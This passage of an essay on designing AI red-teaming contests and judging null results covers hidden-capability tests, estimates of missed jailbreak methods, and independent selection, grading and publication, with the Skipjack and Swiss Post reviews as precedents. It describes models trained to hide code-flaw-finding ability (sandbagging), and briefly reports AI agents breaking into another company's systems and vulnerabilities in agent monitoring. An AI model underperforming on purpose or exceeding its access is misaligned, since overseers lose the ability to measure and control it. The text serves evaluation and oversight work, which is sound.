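The test's value depends on which hidden ability is chosen. Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that finding the ability shows little about the method if a few turns of prompting bring it out, and that failing to find it shows nothing if the training meant to hide it has destroyed it. They built models that find flaws in computer code but report only those that a weaker reviewer would catch. Before this training, the base model found about 71% of the hard flaws in the test set and the reviewer about 8%, so there was a substantial ability to hide.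 To check that the trained models still had it, the researchers looked for the right answer in the models' private reasoning. The strongest version resists prompting much better than earlier models do, but only partly resists training.

Entrants should also be unable to tell the test model from the real one, or they may try harder on one of them. *How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes that such a model should reliably show the planted behaviour, keep its general abilities and produce text and internal activity without obvious signs of tampering. Four earlier projects it reviews all measured how reliably the behaviour appeared, but none reported whether the model's written reasoning looked natural, and only one covered its internal activity, and only in part.

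A model that withholds an answer is an imperfect stand-in for an ordinary elicitation gap, in which the model withholds nothing and only needs a better scaffold. To test a pool on an ordinary gap, a developer could use a real discovery. If its staff have found a scaffold that raises a harmless laboratory-planning score from 40% to 60%, it can keep the scaffold secret, tell the pool that the score to beat is 40%, and count how many teams get near 60%. This tests the skill the contest needs and requires no special training of the model.

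One such test gives only a rough estimate of each team's chance of success. If four of 20 teams succeed, the best estimate is 20%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 44%. Suppose the same 20 teams then find nothing in the real contest. If the probability of a gap was 50% beforehand, and ignoring blind spots, it would fall to about 1% on the best estimate, but only to a little under a quarter at the low end of the interval. If none of the 20 teams finds the planted ability, the organiser should put very little weight on their later failure to find a real one.

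Planting several different kinds of gap would reveal more than planting one. If the pool finds every gap that needs a clever prompt but none that needs fine-tuning, the organiser knows that the pool is weak at fine-tuning and can recruit people with that skill. The organiser can plant only gaps it has thought of, though, so it should ask outsiders to design some of them.

### Counting methods that two teams both found

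Ecologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by marking some, releasing them and seeing how many of the next catch carry a mark. An organiser can do something similar with methods. Suppose one team finds 12 methods and another, working separately, finds 10, of which 6 are the same. The second team found half of the first team's methods. If it also found half of all the methods there are, its 10 imply a total of 20:

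12 × 10 / 6 = 20.

Together the teams found 16 different methods, so an estimated four are missing. With numbers this small, the true total could easily be anywhere from 16 to about 25.

The estimate assumes that the teams search independently and that all methods are equally easy to find. Both assumptions are usually wrong in ways that make the estimate too low. Two teams that learned the same tricks will find the same methods, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate. If both found the same ten methods, the formula would give a total of ten, even if both had missed another 20. *STAR* (2024) warns that testers with an open brief tend towards familiar or easily exploited weaknesses, and that rewards for easily identified harms can make this worse. Even two teams with nothing in common will both find the easy methods. The estimate is therefore best treated as a minimum. It would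 be too high only if the teams had divided up the work or deliberately avoided each other's ideas.

When many teams take part, the most useful number is how many methods only one person found. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) describes how statisticians estimate the number of unseen species from those that turn up rarely, and how Efron and Thisted applied the same reasoning to Shakespeare's vocabulary. They concluded that his writings were consistent with his knowing at least 35,000 words that he never used in them. In the simplest version of this method, if 100 successful attacks include 15 methods that appear only once, the chance that the next success will use a new method is about 15%. In Gray Swan's competition, several families of attacks each came from a single person, which suggests that there were more to find. The total number of successes can't replace this count, because participants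 can raise the total just by rewording the same attack.

This approach has barely been used in AI testing. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) uses it to estimate how many theorems language models know, rather than how many methods testers have missed. No organiser of a closed contest seems to have published an overlap estimate, though some already have the data. They would only need to sort the successful submissions by method and count how many participants found each one.

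After a null result there are no winning methods to count, but the organiser can count every method that improves on a plain prompt, even if it doesn't beat the developer's best score, and treat the developer's staff as one of the teams. If the pool independently rediscovers most of what the staff found and adds little, few methods of that general kind are probably missing. This estimate of how many are missing doesn't show how good they are, and a single excellent method would matter more than four poor ones. The estimate also depends on what counts as the same method. Treating every role-play as one method increases the overlap and makes the search look more complete, so the organiser should fix the rule before anyone sees the results.

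### Comparing the pool with an open one

None of these checks fully reveals the methods a vetted pool would never think of, but people outside the pool might think of them. An organiser could give its vetted pool and an open pool the same harmless task, with the same model, tools, time and prize, and compare the methods they find.

The open pool will usually be larger, so it could find more methods even if vetting causes no blind spots. A fair comparison is between the vetted pool and random groups of the same size from the open pool. Suppose 60 of 400 open entrants find a certain method. A random group of 20 would include at least one of them about 96% of the time, so if none of the 20 vetted entrants finds it, bad luck is an unlikely explanation. The proportion of such common methods that the vetted pool misses gives a rough estimate of *b*. If *b* is 10% instead of the 30% assumed earlier,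 a null result can lower the probability of a gap to 9% at most, instead of 23%.

Nobody appears to have run this comparison. Anthropic's invited programme and public demonstration came close, but the two groups attacked different systems. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) notes that many professionals support large public red-teaming programmes but few people have tried to put the idea into practice. The comparison would cost more than a closed contest alone. An organiser that selects its finalists through an open round could reduce the expense by also giving that round's task to people it had invited directly.

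Results on a stand-in task may not carry over to hazardous questions. A pool of virologists might do poorly on a general puzzle and very well on the real questions, so the task should come from harmless biology. Even then, a bad result is more likely to carry over than a good one. A pool that never tries fine-tuning when the task involves a harmless microbe will probably not try it for a pathogen either, but a pool that misses nothing on the harmless task may still overlook something about pathogens.

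## Whether people outside the contest can trust its result

The organiser of a contest knows or can find out most of what is needed to judge a null result, but an insurer, a regulator or a rival developer knows only what the organiser publishes.

A contest can therefore be sound without giving outsiders much reason to believe its result. Suppose a careful developer recruits 20 excellent entrants, and none of them beats the developer's own tests. A careless developer invites 20 people who were never likely to find anything, and they find nothing. Both can truthfully announce that 20 vetted experts found nothing. To tell the two contests apart, an outsider would want to know who chose the entrants, who graded their work, who paid, and who could have published an unwelcome finding. In OpenAI's and Anthropic's biology bounties, the developer chooses, grades and pays, and its nondisclosure agreement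 gives it most of the control over publication.

That control matters even if everything the developer publishes is true. In the earlier example without a blind spot, a null result from ten teams lowered the probability of a gap from 50% to 26%. Suppose the developer runs three such contests with different teams and announces only one that found nothing. If there is a gap, at least one of the three contests will miss it about 72% of the time, so the announcement should lower the probability only to 42%. Outsiders who haven't heard of the other two contests will think it is 26%.

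An organiser can largely prevent this by announcing every contest before it starts and committing to a date for the results. OpenAI announced its earlier rounds in advance, but its biology bounty now runs continuously, so outsiders have no separate rounds to count.

### Five reviewers and a secret cipher

Governments have faced the same problem with secret technology. In April 1993 the US government proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls but let police with legal authority listen in. Along with each call, the chip would send a "law enforcement access field" containing the call's key, encrypted with a second key. Two government agencies would each hold half of that second key. The National Security Agency (NSA) had designed the chip's cipher, Skipjack, and kept it secret. Critics suspected the cipher had a hidden weakness.

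The President promised to let respected experts from outside government examine the cipher and report publicly. According to *Critics Belittle Data Security Probe* (Gomes, 1993), the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited 11 people, who had to get a security clearance and agree to discuss their findings without revealing how the cipher worked. Six declined, but Gomes does not say why.

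The five who accepted came from a national laboratory, a university and three companies. One of them, David Maher, was working on AT&T's secure telephone, which used the chip. Blaze (2011) recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* that the government had agreed to buy many of these telephones in return for AT&T's cooperation. Anyone who already distrusted the government therefore had a reason to discount Maher's opinion, although none of this shows that he was biased.

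The panel met for three days in June and three in July, did some work in between and reported on July 28. Brickell, Denning and colleagues (1993) acknowledge in *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report* that they did not have time for a full evaluation, which would have taken many person-years. They concentrated on reviewing how the NSA had designed and tested the cipher. They also ran their own tests on an NSA supercomputer, with help from NSA staff.

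Anyone who knew the length of Skipjack's keys could easily check one of their conclusions. The keys were 80 bits long, compared with 56 for the existing standard, DES, so an attacker trying every key would have 2²⁴ (about 17 million) times as many to try. If the cost of computing halved every 18 months, it would take 24 halvings, or 36 years, for the cost of breaking Skipjack this way to fall to what breaking DES cost in 1993.

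The panel also concluded that there was no significant risk of a shortcut, an attack much faster than trying every key. The public had to trust the panel on this point because nobody without a clearance could examine the cipher. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) described the investigation as limited by time and resources.

The government declassified Skipjack on June 24, 1998, and two groups of researchers immediately began attacking it. The best attack in *Cryptanalysis of Skipjack Reduced to 31 Rounds Using Impossible Differentials* (Biham, Biryukov and Shamir, 2005) works on a version with 31 of the cipher's 32 rounds of scrambling. It takes about 2⁷⁸ steps, a quarter of the work of trying all 2⁸⁰ keys, and does not apply directly to the full cipher. The same researchers could also break a version that had all 32 rounds but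 lacked three of the cipher's 320 XOR operations (a simple way of combining bits), in seconds on a personal computer.

These attacks did not overturn the panel's verdict on the full cipher, but they showed a smaller safety margin than a reader in 1993 might have guessed. The public had to wait five years for independent evidence that the panel was right. Open review also exposed reviewers' mistakes when another researcher found in 2001 that several of the second group's published attacks did not work. If the 1993 panel had made a similar mistake, very few people would have been able to notice it.

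### The flaw in the access field

Matt Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, found a problem in a different part of the system without ever seeing the classified design. The NSA had invited Blaze to its headquarters and provided sample cards containing a related chip with the same access field. It asked only that Blaze experiment with them, and agreed that Blaze could publish the results.

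Blaze chose to investigate how the chips stopped users from blocking police access while still using the strong cipher. A receiving chip would not decrypt a message without a valid access field, but it could not check most of what the field contained. It relied on a 16-bit checksum, which has only 65,536 possible values. A user could feed made-up fields to their own chip until it accepted one, then send that field with the message. The other party's chip would accept it too, and the police would find nothing useful in it.

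On May 3, 1994, about a month before the flaw became public, Denning, one of the five reviewers, told Congress that the panel had examined how the chip created the access field and had found no vulnerabilities (Denning 1994, *Testimony Before the Subcommittee on Technology, Environment, and Aviation*). That statement is compatible with Blaze's discovery, because the reviewers had checked whether an eavesdropper could get the keys, while Blaze looked at whether a user could cheat the police. But a member of Congress who heard "no vulnerabilities" could easily have believed that the panel had ruled out both problems.

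Brickell and colleagues on the panel gave cheating as a reason for keeping Skipjack secret, since anyone who knew the algorithm could build devices that worked with legitimate ones but did not provide a proper access field. Blaze achieved much the same thing without knowing the algorithm.

NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* pointed out that the flaw did not endanger users' privacy. It quoted Blaze's remark that a 28-minute delay was too long for setting up a telephone call. NIST added that government researchers had known users could defeat the access feature and had accepted this. If that is true, the designers knew about a limitation that the public learned of only when an outsider was free to write about it.

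The panel had promised a final report on the wider system, including the escrow arrangements, and Denning told Congress that this review was still under way. Stewart (1996) wrote in a September mailing-list post, *Another briefing in Atlanta on the NRC crypto report*, that the panel had never released the report, though such a post is weak evidence. But at least until May 1994, the public had the panel's full findings on the cipher and only scattered remarks about the rest of the system. Jim Bidzos, whose company sold a rival encryption product, had complained in July 1993 that the review was too narrow because there were many other places to tamper with the system.

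The NSA had picked both Blaze and the panel members, but they worked on different terms. The panel members were given a question, worked largely from the NSA's own evaluation and could not publish the details. Blaze had much less information, but he chose his own question and could publish everything. An organiser can give a closed pool some of that freedom, for example by letting entrants report problems outside the set questions and describe them publicly once it is safe.

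### Swiss Post's voting system

In 2019 Swiss Post let outsiders inspect an internet voting system that professionals had already audited. It gave the source code to people who registered and accepted its terms, and ran a public test in which anyone who signed up could try to break in.

The researchers Sarah Jamie Lewis, Olivier Pereira and Vanessa Teague found a serious flaw in Swiss Post's voting system by studying its code. The system shuffled encrypted votes so that nobody could link a vote to a voter, then produced a mathematical proof that it had not changed any votes. The proof was reliable only if nobody knew how certain numbers used to make it were related, and the system did not ensure this. Someone who controlled the right part of the system could have changed votes and still produced a proof that passed. At least two other specialists found the same flaw independently.

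Several people independently found the flaw within weeks of being able to look, so it was not extremely hard to find, and the earlier auditors must have lacked the right expertise, time or instructions. However, Swiss Post said that the error in the code had been identified in 2017 and that its supplier, Scytl, had not fully corrected it. If so, part of the failure was that nobody made sure the error was fixed. The organiser of a successful contest could also fail to make sure that a problem found in the contest is fixed, and publishing the result would give outsiders a chance to notice.

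Neither case shows how often vetted reviewers miss something. People remember these reviews because somebody later found a flaw, and a closed review that got everything right would attract much less attention. The outsiders Lewis, Pereira and Teague could also read the code and publish a full explanation for other cryptographers to check. A biology contest cannot give everyone those advantages, since nobody could responsibly publish a hazardous answer to prove that a model had produced it. An AI developer's credibility therefore has to depend more on how it organises the review.

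### Who chooses and who pays

Several proposals published in 2026 on independent review of AI companies address the same conflicts of interest, though none is mainly about contests.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes the broadest proposal, which is that outside auditors should examine whole companies as well as their models. It defines four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which it describes as the best of current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the highest, which is not yet feasible, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. A contest run by the developer would fall near the bottom of this scale, because entrants normally have to trust the developer about which model they are testing and whether the public will get the same one.

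Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships and wait for a period before moving between auditing and the industry. They also want standard terms that stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes how such shopping affected credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies that rated their securities, and a bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could go to another.

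They propose that AI companies pay into a compulsory fund and that an independent administrator choose the evaluator for each job. A company could object to an evaluator because of a documented conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications, but could not pick a replacement. Most of the institutions this requires do not exist yet. In September 2026 California passed a law under which the state can recognise verification organisations, though it does not require developers to use one. From 2028, Illinois will require the largest developers to have annual independent audits.

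*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) builds on a commitment that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI made in September to give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees. The paper proposes that these evaluators work inside the companies continuously, under terms agreed in advance. It argues that evaluators who can talk to staff and test live systems will find problems that are invisible from outside. In a pilot in March, an employee of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks at Anthropic testing how it monitors its own AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

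Kalkar and colleagues are suspicious of the trend towards embedding. They think it makes evaluation on the developers' terms seem normal, and that evaluators and company staff already share too many friends and assumptions. They also have a stake in the answer, since two of their organisations work on independent evaluation and might benefit from a fund that pays for it.

Charnock and colleagues say that so few people have the relevant skills that excluding everyone with past ties to a developer would be impractical, so they prefer disclosure. Kalkar and colleagues worry that people from such a small circle will overlook the same things. Both points seem right. Disclosure can reveal that an evaluator owns shares in the developer, but it does little about shared blind spots, and addressing those requires people from outside the circle.

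### A pool the developer did not pick

A contest could combine parts of both proposals. The developer would set minimum conditions for security and legal eligibility, and an independent selector would choose from the applicants who met them. The developer could veto an applicant only by giving the selector a specific reason, and the selector would publish the number of vetoes. If 60 applicants qualified for 20 places, outsiders would have little reason to worry if the developer vetoed two, but they would know it had largely chosen the pool itself if it vetoed 35.

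Even an independent selector who comes from the same circle as the developer's staff may, in good faith, invite the same people the developer would have. Selectors should therefore publish the selection rule beforehand and keep some places for people from outside the usual channels. Filling those places by lot from applicants who pass a qualifying task would make favouritism difficult, though it would somewhat lower the average skill of participants.

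Conflicts of interest also work differently for entrants than for auditors. Kalkar and colleagues say that evaluators should not earn more for a favourable result or for finding more failures. A prize contest deliberately pays entrants more for finding failures. That is acceptable because entrants want to win and someone else can check whether they did, but it would be a bad way to pay the graders.

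The worrying entrants are those who would lose more money by winning than they would gain. For example, a former employee who owns $1 million of the developer's shares would lose $30,000 if a damaging discovery lowered the share price by 3%, which is more than the $25,000 that OpenAI first offered for a universal jailbreak. Former employees may be excellent at elicitation, so banning them all would be wasteful. An organiser could admit them but not count them as independent entrants when interpreting a null result.

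Choosing entrants independently also doesn't make them independent evaluators. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, distinguish taking part in an evaluation from having authority over it. They ask who decides what to test and how to score it, and who controls the models, computers and money the test needs. They apply these questions to 12 African evaluation projects and to three exercises in which government AI safety institutes tested models together.

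In the joint exercises, the institutes in charge also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya's institute designed new tasks on fraud and phishing for the third exercise, but the published records do not show it running any models. They do not show Canada's institute running any either, and Canada is much richer than Kenya, so national income alone cannot explain the division of labour. The records also do not show whether either country wanted a larger role.

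None of the African projects that designed their own evaluation but did not control the infrastructure reached more than partial independence. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that this is partly true by definition, because they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. It is also only a pattern across 12 projects, not a statistical result.

Entrants in a biology bounty have even less authority than Kenya did. They choose their attacks, but the developer sets the questions, runs the model, grades the answers and can end their access. A hundred entrants from different countries would make the pool more varied, but they would all depend on the developer. An independent body should therefore be able to rerun the important tests. It would try the best submissions on the released model. It would also try the developer's own method, because a null result depends on the developer's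 score being genuine.

An embedded evaluator could also be most useful to a contest when outsiders need to trust its result. Someone inside the company could confirm that entrants had received the model the developer claimed to be testing, that the model hadn't changed during the contest, and that no submission had disappeared. Entrants working through a chat window cannot check any of this.

### Who grades

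A contest with an independent pool of participants can still produce a misleading null result if the developer marks the answers. The developer might insist on more detail than a malicious user would need, or overlook an answer in an unusual form.

The joint testing exercises suggest that the second problem is real. In the third exercise, automated scoring was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Adan and colleagues note that the people best placed to notice such errors had the least control over the scoring tools. They do not claim that one caused the other. If a developer tunes an automatic grader on its own staff's answers, the grader may well work worst on the unfamiliar answers that outsiders were invited to produce.

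Graders from outside the company could mark the entrants' answers mixed with answers from the developer's own tests, without knowing which were which, so that they applied the same standard to both. Two people could mark a sample separately, and the organiser could publish how often they agreed. Kalkar and colleagues also borrow from forensic laboratories the practice of hiding test cases in an evaluator's ordinary work. A contest organiser could do this by mixing in some answers that specialists had already judged correct or wrong.

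The graders need biological expertise and clearance to read hazardous answers, so they will probably come from a small community where many people know the developer's staff. Blind marking hides whose answer a grader is reading, which makes it hard to favour a friend.

The organiser must also set the grading rule before the contest. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to record their plan before testing begins, justify any later changes and report planned tests separately from exploratory ones. The questions and marking scheme for a biology contest have to stay secret, but the organiser can publish a cryptographic hash of them, a short string of characters computed from the full text. Changing one word of the text would change the string, and nobody can work backwards from the string to the text. The organiser should add some random characters to the text before computing the hash, to stop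 people from confirming guesses. After the contest, a cleared reviewer could recompute the hash and confirm that the text had not changed. The reviewer should also give an opinion on whether the questions were good, since the hash would not show that.

### Who can publish bad news

Reviewers are more believable when they are free to report unwelcome findings. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to keep editorial control and publish detailed reports at least every three months. The developer could correct factual errors and remove sensitive information, but could not remove a finding because it was unfavourable. The evaluators would state whether any deletion affected their conclusions.

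Outside reviews of AI developers have so far fallen short of this standard. In July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The published report describes the investigation's methods and the limits on access. But OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the engagement, and the evaluators could not query the model involved. METR's wider report on risks at four developers also left out some supporting context without marking each omission.

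Some agreements might include an exit clause, which lets the developer block the findings as long as the evaluators can announce that the review took place. Charnock and colleagues think this could persuade reluctant developers to take part, but acknowledge that it could keep bad news from the public. Outsiders who know about the clause should treat withheld findings as a bad sign, because a developer with a clean report has good reason to release it. The clause is most misleading when outsiders don't know about it and assume that a completed review was a successful one.

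For a contest, the independent selector or graders could hold the right to publish. They would release a short statement on an agreed date, whatever the result, and the developer could ask them only to remove hazardous details. Kalkar and colleagues similarly propose a standard public statement of each evaluation's scope, result and limitations. They would also let evaluators conclude that they had too little evidence, so that a developer could not pass by withholding access. If half the entrants in a contest never got working accounts, the statement should report too little evidence rather than a null result.

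### What an organiser can publish safely

Most of what outsiders need to know to judge the result would not help anyone build a weapon. Anthropic has already published much of this information for its first invited programme, which tested a prototype of its safety classifiers.

| Fact | What it helps an outsider judge | Anthropic's first invited programme |
|---|---|---|
| Number who applied and were invited | How selective the organiser was | About 800 applied, 405 invited |
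| Number who refused the terms | Whether the NDA shrank the pool | Not given |
| Number active, with the definition | How many people really tried | About 183, with at least 15 queries and three blocks |
| Hours worked | Whether the effort matched the threat group's | An estimated 4,720 |
| Backgrounds | Whether entrants might share a blind spot | General description |
| Access and feedback | What entrants were able to try | A prototype, usually with one retry |
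| Grading rule | Whether the standard was reasonable | At least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer, on all ten questions |
| Full and partial successes | How close entrants came | None of 113 reports passed all ten questions, nine passed more than six |

These figures let outsiders criticise the programme by showing, for instance, how many invitees never became active and how briefly the average entrant worked. Anthropic's account of its later campaigns gives the numbers of queries and serious jailbreaks for each system. Anthropic also discloses that experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks in a system that the bounty's entrants had not fully broken. Publishing this unfavourable result makes the company's favourable ones more believable.

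Anthropic's announcement about Claude Fable 5, as reported in the press, was much less informative. It gave the total time testers spent, over 1,000 hours, but readers cannot tell from this whether a few people made long attempts or many made short ones.

OpenAI's announcements of its biology bounty give the prizes and entry requirements, and until July 2026 they also gave the number of questions. OpenAI published them as each round opened, so they could not include results. It doesn't seem to have published a count of applicants, entrants or successful attacks since, so outsiders cannot calculate how much evidence a null result in that programme would provide.

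In a pool of 12 participants, a description such as "a virologist from a small country who used to work at a DNA-synthesis company" may identify one person, so the organiser should publish backgrounds only in broad groups. It may also need to delay announcing a successful jailbreak until the developer has fixed it. The organiser can set the announcement date before the contest begins and publish the number of successes on that date, even if it is zero.

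An organiser can also keep a contest's records so that more people can examine them once that is safe. The public could test Skipjack in 1998 because the government still had the design and chose to release it. A contest organiser could deposit the questions, logs and grades with a secure independent body and let cleared researchers re-examine the result later with better methods. They might find that the graders missed a success, or that a method the entrants never tried works on the old model. Either finding would come too late for the original release decision, but it would show how far to trust the organiser's next null result.
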